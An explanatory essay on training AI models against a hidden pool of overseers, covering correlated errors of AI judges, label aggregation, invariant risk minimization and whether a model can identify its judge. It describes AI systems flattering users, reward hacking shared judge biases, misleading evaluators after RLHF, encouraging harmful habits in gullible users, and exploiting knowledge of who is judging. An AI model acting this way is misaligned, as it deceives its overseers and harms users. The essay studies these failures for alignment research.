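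The theorem assumes that the true function is among those the student can learn, and that the student finds the best fit to its labels. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately when the student has limited data or can only come close to the true function.

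The proof is geometric. The functions that the student can learn form a region that contains the truth, and the teacher is somewhere outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. Because the region is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By an extension of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging this gives the result.

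If the student can imitate its teacher perfectly, the teacher is inside the region. The closest point to the teacher is then the teacher itself, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing.

When the student can't tell which overseer was drawn, squared error trains it toward the pool's mean. A student that can represent the mean will learn it exactly, including its errors. It may still be more accurate than most of its overseers. Averaging also lowers the squared error. If the true value is 10 and three overseers estimate 12, 13 and 17, their squared errors average 20.7, while the squared error of their mean, 14, is 16. The difference of 4.7 is the variance among the overseers. The student gets this improvement by predicting the mean correctly, and it gets no closer to the true value than 14.

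Charikar and colleagues suggest that a student might learn from several weak models and gain nearly the sum of its misfits with each, but they leave this as an open question. They compare it to an AI system that learns from many people while discarding each one's flaws. Their theorem doesn't guarantee a gain that large when overseers are drawn at random. If the student's functions form a convex set, its misfit with the pool's mean can't exceed its average misfit with the individual overseers.

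*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) later extended the theorem beyond squared error, proving similar results for classification. It also replaces the convexity assumption by letting the student blend several strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) shows that a student will outperform its teacher if it converges to the "posterior mean teacher", roughly the average of the teachers it could have learned from. This result requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. In a worked regression example, a sufficiently large student converges to this average. Greater capacity can therefore bring a student closer to the average teacher, which helps it discard individual teachers'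 errors but not the errors they all share.

### When random judges do deter gaming

Varied judges do better in strategic classification, the study of people who change how they present themselves to get a favorable decision. For instance, if a bank publishes its rule for approving loans, applicants might adjust their finances to satisfy it. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Geary and Gouk consider an institution that publishes a pool of rules and secretly draws one at random for each applicant. The best random mixture can never be worse than the best single rule, because the institution can choose the same rule every time.

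Applicants in this model pay a cost to change their applications. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so turning a certain rejection into a certain acceptance is worth 2. When two rules are equally likely, satisfying only one of them is worth half as much. Geary and Gouk identify three ways in which this discourages gaming:

- **Dilution:** Some applicants could afford to satisfy either rule but not both. They have to choose one, and they succeed half the time.
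- **Deterrence:** Some applicants would have to pay between 1 and 2 to satisfy one rule. They would pay this if they knew the rule would apply, but not for an even chance.
- **Settling:** Some applicants already satisfy one of the rules. They would have changed their application to satisfy the other if it were the only one, but they now accept their even chance.

In one constructed example of dilution, mixing two rules reduces the error rate from 61% to 50%. In another, deterrence helps reduce it from 43% to 34%. Mixing can also do harm, because an applicant who deserves acceptance may face the one rule that rejects them. The best rules to combine are therefore accurate ones that applicants would have to game in different ways.

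Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on three datasets. At the level of gaming difficulty most favorable to the mixture on each dataset, it was more accurate than the best single tree by 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on credit risk and 15 on house prices. The advantage appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult. Nobody games when it is too hard, so there is nothing to deter, and when it is very easy, everyone can satisfy both trees and accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

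Adding more than two trees brought little benefit. Geary and Gouk tried every equal mixture of a given size from a set of 30 trees. Larger mixtures did slightly better than pairs on the fraud data, but on the other two datasets additional trees sometimes reduced accuracy. This suggests a few overseers with different weaknesses could be more useful than a large pool chosen for its size, although decision trees that judge loan applications are very different from people who judge an AI model's answers.

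The analogy also depends on how much effort a false answer takes, and a model can write "yes" as easily as "no". Dilution can still work against errors that only some overseers make, because no single answer satisfies both an overseer who believes the diamond is safe and one who believes it is gone. When all the overseers share an error, one false answer satisfies them all. Random selection then doesn't help, just as it doesn't when both rules are easy to game.

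A varied pool could add an intermediate amount of work for the model when deceiving an overseer takes effort, such as forging a document or building an argument around that person's beliefs. If each overseer would fall for a different forgery, a model that doesn't know who will judge it has to prepare several or accept a lower chance of success. Hiding which overseer was drawn could then make deception not worth the effort, unless a single forgery would fool the whole pool.

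## When does the pool's average judgment differ from the truth?

A mixture simulator does no harm on questions where the truth is the pool's most popular answer, because an honest reporter would give the same answer. The value of a varied pool therefore depends on how often most overseers prefer a false answer, and on whether adding overseers makes this less common.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

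The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. Suppose each member of a group answers the same yes-or-no question, all are right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches 1.

If three overseers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such overseers, the majority is right 92% of the time. A mixture simulator would do equally well, because when there are only two possible answers, the majority's answer has the highest average approval.

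The assumption that overseers vote independently is the weak one. Overseers who never meet and vote in secret cannot influence one another, but their votes can still be correlated through common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Two jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake. A shared language, a shared method or a noisy courtroom can have a similar effect. Hiding the overseers from the model or from each other does not remove these causes.

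Suppose that one question in six is misleading. Each overseer is right 20% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. Within each type of question, their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy now improves much less as the pool grows.

| Number of overseers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one question in six misleading |
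|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 25 | 98% | 83% |

The last column cannot rise above five sixths, or 83%, because extra overseers improve accuracy only on the ordinary questions. On the misleading ones, they lower it from 10% for a majority of three to about 1% for a majority of eleven. A model trained on the larger pool would learn the wrong answer to those questions more reliably.

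Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind and summed it up as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem assumes that questions are helpful to any given degree at least as often as they are misleading to the same degree, and that all members are equally competent on any given question. If new members are much less competent than the existing ones, a larger group can do worse.

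The pool is more likely to pick the right answer when a question has more than two possible answers, because the right answer then only needs more votes than each wrong answer. Suppose 40% of overseers choose the right answer out of four. If the rest split evenly over the three wrong answers, each of those gets 20% and the right answer wins. But if three quarters of them choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins with 45%.

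### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested whether a model could outplay everyone it learned from. The study trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500.

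The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above the best players in their training data, but only when they almost always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. A model that predicts the moves of many players learns the mixture of their moves, much like a model that predicts the label of a randomly drawn overseer. If it picks moves at random from that mixture, it blunders about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best player if the players are weighted equally.

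Choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a majority vote. Weak players often blunder in different ways, so no single blunder is as popular as a good move. The vote made a large difference in only a few positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Reinforcement learning that strongly favors higher rewards has a similar effect.

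The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too little variety in the data. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who sometimes makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a much stronger player who makes random mistakes. In common positions, the players rated up to 1500 did choose less varied moves than the weaker groups. However, the other two models also stopped at about 1500, so a limit on what such a small model can learn would also explain the result.

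The chess result shows that a mixture simulator can be better than every overseer in its pool, but only if the overseers' mistakes are scattered enough to be outvoted. Zhang and colleagues described the effect as removing errors and did not claim that it lets a model find solutions that no human expert could.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as overseers and can easily assemble a pool from different companies, but the models' mistakes overlap much more than their variety suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more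 often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Later work has expressed this overlap as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

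The correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. As a panel grows, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to approaches 1/*ρ*, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Together, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been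 independent.

The usual ways of adding variety did not help. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of task with 32 models and still found only about two effective votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better, which is closer to how developers use judges in training. Their main panel had five open-weight models, each prompted in two ways. They also tested three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

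| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, three tasks | 32 | not given here | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

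The three recent models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The questions that were difficult for the weaker models did not explain this overlap. Frontier and open-weight models shared few errors, so combining them raised the effective number of independent judges.

A higher effective number does not necessarily bring the pool's verdict closer to the truth. The majority of the three recent models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, because the weaker judges made so many more mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two influences. If two judges wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then the probability that both accept the same false claim is

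*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Two judges who are each wrong on 8% of claims would both be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent, and on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of claims would both be wrong on 9% even if their errors were independent.

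Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer may therefore gain very little by choosing overseers from different makers.

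Choosing overseers by the errors they actually make looks more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with lower-ranked ones. A related measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and its accuracy rose slightly. They needed human labels to compare the models and make these choices.

### A bias that averages out and one that does not

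*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical question answering by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), shows both an individual and a shared bias. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding more to familiar style or reasoning than to names.

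Drawing the judge at random greatly weakens a judge's bias toward its own answers. Each judge scores a given answer only one time in eight, so its 1.22-place preference for its own answers raises their average rank by 1.22/8, or about 0.15 places. A random draw helps less if the pool contains models from the same family. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. With two of the eight judges in each family, a family's answers keep an average advantage of about 0.32 places.

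The judges also tended to favor longer answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after Ansari and colleagues controlled for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. This figure is an average over the judges, so picking one at random doesn't reduce it. The longer answers may have been better, though, and the physicians had not finished reviewing them.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of people and twelve AI judges on the same 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the judges chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, the judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the responses had similar lengths and 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Training a model with judges drawn at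 random from this pool would still reward it for padding its answers.

The five best judges in this study shared many other errors. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an average error rate of 38%. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that people rejected. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. Only one person labeled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

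Some shared errors are easier to identify. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested AI judges on riddles from many communities, some of which have several valid answers. The judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternatives, but only about 5% of answers that people had labeled simply correct. Two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to give the expected answer even when it could give another valid one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of automated judge made many of the same mistakes as language models, possibly because they all applied the grading criteria too literally.

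Training can make a modest shared bias more serious, because it searches for answers that score well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze a simple version in which a model produces *K* candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score from *J* judges. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average error is

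*v* = *σ*²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Adding judges shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second approaches *ρσ*². With a correlation of 0.56, the average score of three judges has 71% of the variance of a single judge's score, and adding more judges can't bring it below 56%. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the average score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*), apart from any constant bias on that question. Increasing *K* from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of 1.7. A larger search can therefore find answers that benefit more from the judges' shared error, even with the same judges.

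### Large crowds of people

People's mistakes may be more independent of one another than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But this comparison can't detect mistakes that most people share, because it treats the majority verdict of the same 100 people as the correct answer. The estimate also leaves out any individual habits, because it comes from simulated panels drawn from the overall distribution of labels.

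Public feedback on chatbots offers a rougher test with a much larger and more varied pool. On LMArena, a website for comparing AI models, visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers do not know which visitor will judge an answer, so this resembles selecting an undisclosed overseer from the pool.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a score that put an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in second place on LMArena. Meta released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji. It also said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. Meta could do this without knowing anything about the individual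 voters, because it only needed a style that enough of them liked.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also from 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how developers could learn such preferences. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In their experiment, training on data from the site improved results on a related benchmark by up to 112%. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, replying that this benchmark used an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions instead of human votes. It also defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer.

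LMArena had already tried to correct for one shared preference. In 2024 it began estimating how much an answer's length and formatting affected votes, so it could rank models as if their styles were the same. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank. The correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure. It can also penalize a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

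These votes measure preference, and a cheerful answer is not necessarily false. The flattery of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, came closer to conflicting with the truth. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and it noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Small trials with users before the release had looked positive, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

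A large pool of users did not cancel out this error, because most people like some agreement. Their opinions vary a great deal, but each user reveals theirs in the conversation, so the model can agree with everyone by adapting what it says to each person. The case is also an imperfect example of a hidden draw, because the person who asks the question also rates the answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects correctness. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to check each answer from a model before and after this training, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming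 task.

The model was trained on rewards from automated substitutes for human judgment, so it could not have learned these evaluators' individual habits, but what it had learned still misled them. On the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming task, it wrote code that passed simple tests but was harder to read and check. These methods exploit the limited time and attention the evaluators shared, so replacing one hurried evaluator with another would not have stopped them.

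## Can comparing overseers separate the truth from their errors?

A model that isn't told which overseer was drawn learns from their pooled verdicts, but the developer knows who gave each one. That record could be useful because overseers differ in their individual errors, while the truth is the same for all of them.

The simplest way to use a pool of overseers would be to ask the reporter the same question several times, name a different overseer each time, and penalize any change in the answer. An individual simulator would fail this test, but a mixture simulator would pass because it gives the pool's favorite answer whoever is judging. A more useful method has to compare the overseers' verdicts instead of the reporter's answers.

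The developer can compare overseers without telling the model who is judging. The overseer's name can be left out of the model's input and still be used to calculate the reward, although the model may guess the name from other clues. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes what developers lose by discarding records of where data came from. MNIST, the popular version of a well-known set of handwritten digits, shuffles together digits from different writers, which destroys the information about which patterns hold for every writer. Pooling verdicts without names likewise destroys the information about which patterns hold for every overseer.

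### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, but it applies to any group that judges the same questions.

Their model assumes that each question has one true answer and that, given that answer, the overseers' errors are independent. Each overseer has an unknown error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true answer.

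The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each overseer's error table as if the guesses were correct, then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to overseers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose three overseers answer yes-or-no questions, and overseer *i* is right with probability *aᵢ* whichever answer is true. Two overseers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

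*Aᵢⱼ* = *aᵢaⱼ* + (1 − *aᵢ*)(1 − *aⱼ*)

If *eᵢ* = 2*aᵢ* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, this simplifies to *eᵢeⱼ* = 2*Aᵢⱼ* − 1. The developer observes three agreement rates:

- The first and second overseers agree on 77% of questions, so *e*₁*e*₂ = 0.54.
- The first and third agree on 68%, so *e*₁*e*₃ = 0.36.
- The second and third agree on 62%, so *e*₂*e*₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *e*₁² = 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81. If *e*₁ is 0.9, the first overseer is right 95% of the time, and the other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. Two overseers would not be enough, because their single agreement rate cannot determine two separate accuracies.

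But *e*₁ could also be −0.9. Overseers who are right 5%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as these three. The developer has to assume that the overseers are better than chance. In this example, assuming this about one overseer is enough, because the products are all positive, which means the three are either all better than chance or all worse. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

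The estimated accuracies can overturn a majority. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and the first overseer says yes while the other two say no. The first verdict favors yes by 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05), and the other two together favor no by 9.3 to 1 (0.8/0.2 × 0.7/0.3), so yes is correct with 67% probability. If one overseer were drawn at random, no would win approval two thirds of the time, so a mixture simulator would learn to say no, while a model trained on the corrected label would learn to say yes.

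This correction takes more work than picking an overseer at random. It compares how often overseers agree, so several of them have to judge the same answers, at least for a sample.

### When the overseers agree on something false

The calculation assumes that the truth is the only thing that makes overseers agree. Suppose the three overseers share a set of beliefs that is wrong on 10% of questions, and they independently report the shared belief 95%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their agreement rates are the same as before, so the method again estimates accuracies of 95%, 80% and 70%, but their real accuracies are 86%, 74% and 66%. The corrected labels reproduce the false beliefs, and adding overseers with the same beliefs would only increase the method's confidence in those errors.

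Some shared errors can be detected in the votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that wrongly assumes judges' errors are independent can keep making mistakes however many judges it consults, even if every judge is better than chance.

Suppose that when the true answer is no, about 70% of a very large panel says no. When the true answer is yes, 95% of the panel agrees on an answer, but that answer is right only four times in five. A method that assumes the judges err independently treats a 95% vote for no as overwhelming evidence for no. If half the questions have the answer yes, it gets 10% of all questions wrong. A method that uses the panel's known voting patterns can get almost every question right, because a 95% vote in either direction means the answer is yes. It would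 fail if mistaken votes for no had the same 70% split as correct ones.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also models shared errors. In its model, judges respond both to an answer's quality and to hidden features, such as length, that sway many judges at once. If three groups of judges are independent of one another once quality and these features are fixed, the three-way pattern of their scores reveals how each hidden factor affects each judge.

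The pattern doesn't show which of the factors is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation, and suggest checking this against a small set of human ratings when it is doubtful. If length affected every judge's scores more than quality did, the method could treat length as quality.

Both groups tested their methods on AI judges and measured accuracy against human or reference labels. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models, and Balasubramanian and colleagues used six, most of them larger. The table compares a majority vote with a Dawid–Skene-type model and a model that allows for shared errors.

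| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Independent errors assumed | Shared errors modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer | 11–20 | 52% | 55% | 56% |
| Toxic comments | 11–20 | 69% | 74% | 75% |
| Better answer (PKU) | 11–20 | 70% | 55% | 78% |
| Safer answer (PKU) | 11–20 | 70% | 55% | 73% |
| Preferred forum reply | 11–20 | 63% | 61% | 70% |
| Preferred summary | 11–20 | 60% | 71% | 81% |
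| Relevant passages | 6 | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 6 | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Correct summaries | 6 | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Dawid–Skene did much worse than a majority vote on the two PKU tasks, possibly because it treated a shared bias as the truth. Modeling shared errors beat the majority vote on all nine tasks. However, a second version of Zhao and colleagues' method, which uses only the correlations between pairs of judges, did worse than the majority vote on three of their six tasks.

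Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their method could resist deliberate gaming. They gave the judges worthless answers, each a short phrase or symbol known to fool AI judges. The majority vote accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and their method never did. The majority vote accepted "Solution" 56% of the time, and their method still accepted it 37% of the time.

Correcting for each judge's reliability has a smaller effect when the judges rate answers on a scale. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined ratings from 100 random panels of five AI judges. With 50 news summaries to learn from, the correlation with human ratings was 0.518 for the plain average, 0.514 for Dawid–Skene and 0.545 for Ahn's method. With all 1,600 summaries, the correlations rose to 0.543, 0.561 and 0.568, respectively.

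Dawid–Skene needs more data than Ahn's method because it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge on a five-point scale. Ahn's method treats the ratings as ordered, so it needs only five numbers per judge. Ahn warns that the combined score still contains any bias that all the judges share.

### Treating each overseer as an environment

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, looks for patterns that hold in every "environment", or set of conditions under which data is collected. In their example, which used images of digits, a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. Its color predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Ordinary training on the pooled images favors color, which is right 85% of the time on average. In a third environment, used only for testing, color was right 10% of the time.

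In the overseer version, each overseer is an environment, truth replaces shape, and length replaces color. Both overseers like long answers, so hiding which one is drawn would not stop a model from learning to write them. But because they like length to different degrees, a method that compares the overseers could identify the bias and discard it.

The model has two parts in this method. A representation Φ picks out features of an answer, and a classifier *w* uses them to predict the verdict. If *Rₑ* is the average loss on overseer *e*'s verdicts, training solves

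minimize Σₑ *Rₑ*(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must also minimize *Rₑ*(*w* ∘ Φ) for each overseer *e* separately

The second condition excludes length, because the best prediction from length is 80% for one overseer and 90% for the other. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty that grows when scaling the model's predictions up or down would improve the fit in any single environment. Unlike Dawid–Skene, the method doesn't need overseers to judge the same questions.

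The method does need the truth to predict every overseer's verdicts in the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues allow some environments to be noisier than others, but the expected label, given its causes, must stay the same. Numerical scores meet this condition if each overseer's errors average zero. Yes-or-no verdicts violate it if, for example, one overseer approves 95% of true answers and another approves 80%. The method would then penalize the model for relying on the truth, just as it does for relying on length. A developer could try to correct for this by estimating the overseers' error rates first.

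If length predicted both overseers' verdicts 85% of the time, the method would keep it, because length would be as consistent across overseers as the truth and would predict their verdicts better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text classification, avoids this problem by making misleading cues stronger in some training sets than in others. A developer with a pool of overseers has to rely on the differences that already exist between their biases.

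### How large would the pool have to be?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that even biases that vary between environments can remain if there are too few environments. In the paper's linear model, the environments must outnumber the features whose relationship with the label varies. Otherwise, some solution that uses those features satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower loss than the truly invariant solution.

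This happens because biases can balance each other. Suppose one overseer's approved answers have, on average, 2 more units of length and 1 more unit of formatting than its rejected ones, while for a second overseer the differences are 1 and 2. The sum of length and formatting differs by 3 units for both overseers, so if the features are equally noisy for both, the method treats the sum as a stable pattern. A third overseer with differences of 2 and 2 would show that the pattern isn't stable, because the sum would differ by 4 units.

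By this rule, a pool of twelve overseers can eliminate at most eleven biases that vary among them. That may be enough if the overseers differ only in how much they like a few things, such as length, confidence and flattery. But if each new overseer brings a new quirk, the number of biases grows as fast as the pool. With twelve overseers and twelve quirks of equal strength, the number of quirks an answer satisfies predicts every overseer's verdict equally well. The method would keep that pattern, and the model could learn to write answers that cater to every overseer's quirk.

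Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is more worrying for large neural networks. They construct a predictor that relies only on the invariant features for almost all of the training data and nearly satisfies the practical version of the method. In environments different enough from the training ones, it relies on the misleading features, and it is almost always wrong if their correlation with the correct answer has reversed. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. An overseer simulator like this would look honest on familiar questions but fail on unfamiliar ones.

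In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) acknowledges that there was only limited evidence that the method, which he helped invent, works better than ordinary training. He still argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, and suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. He notes that this can expose errors caused by how a question is framed, but not errors that run through the model's whole training data. Finding those would take other models, outside documents or experiments. Other models may help less than he hopes, because AI judges from different companies share many mistakes.

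A small set of trusted labels can also expose shared errors. In the earlier example, checking 100 questions would show that the first overseer was right on about 86 of them, compared with the 95 that Dawid–Skene predicted. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studies whether developers with a limited number of such labels should use them to calibrate every judge or to select a smaller panel. But both approaches require questions that someone can answer reliably. In the vault example, the same trick may have fooled everyone who could label the footage.

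## Can the model work out who is judging it?

A model may recognize an unnamed overseer from the question, the conversation or the setting. If it can tell when a particular overseer is judging, hiding which overseer was drawn doesn't discourage it from copying that overseer's mistakes.

In the example with three overseers, the best simulator scored 98% under a hidden draw and 100% when it knew the judge. Suppose the model can tell who is judging on a share *q* of occasions, whatever the question. Its best score is then

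100*q* + 98(1 − *q*) = 98 + 2*q* percent

The honest reporter still scores 94%. At *q* = 1/2 the simulator reaches 99%, and at *q* = 1 the hidden draw no longer has any effect. Recognition also raises the simulator's false answers from 40 to 60 per thousand questions, because it copies each overseer's individual errors as well as the shared ones.

The model doesn't have to recognize every overseer. If it can recognize only one of the three, *q* is 1/3 and the best score is 98.7%.

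Vague clues about who is judging are less useful to a model seeking approval. If one overseer is wrong about a yes-or-no question, and the model assigns probability *p* to that overseer being the judge, the false answer will be approved with probability *p* and the true answer with probability 1 − *p*. Copying the mistake therefore improves the model's chance of approval only if *p* is above one half. To raise *p* that high, a clue must be more than twice as likely to appear with that overseer as with the others in a pool of three, and more than eleven times as likely in a pool of twelve. By contrast, a model that predicts labels can use any clue, however weak, to reduce its loss.

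### Training on users' ratings

Developers can collect users' ratings cheaply, but the person who rates an answer is also the person the model has been talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what chatbots learn from such ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the bottom sixteenth.

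In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit, and the chatbot saw a short profile of each user. Only some users would reward it for encouraging the habit, and their profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users.

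A chatbot that couldn't tell the groups apart would have had no reason to encourage the habit, since doing so would have pleased 2% of users but lowered its ratings from the other 98%. A hidden draw of overseers works the same way, because a model that can't tell who is judging it can't cater to one overseer without risking lower ratings from the others.

Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, using equal numbers of both groups:

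- When the profiles were gone but the users' opening messages still made the difference fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from the profiles.
- When the messages barely differed, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
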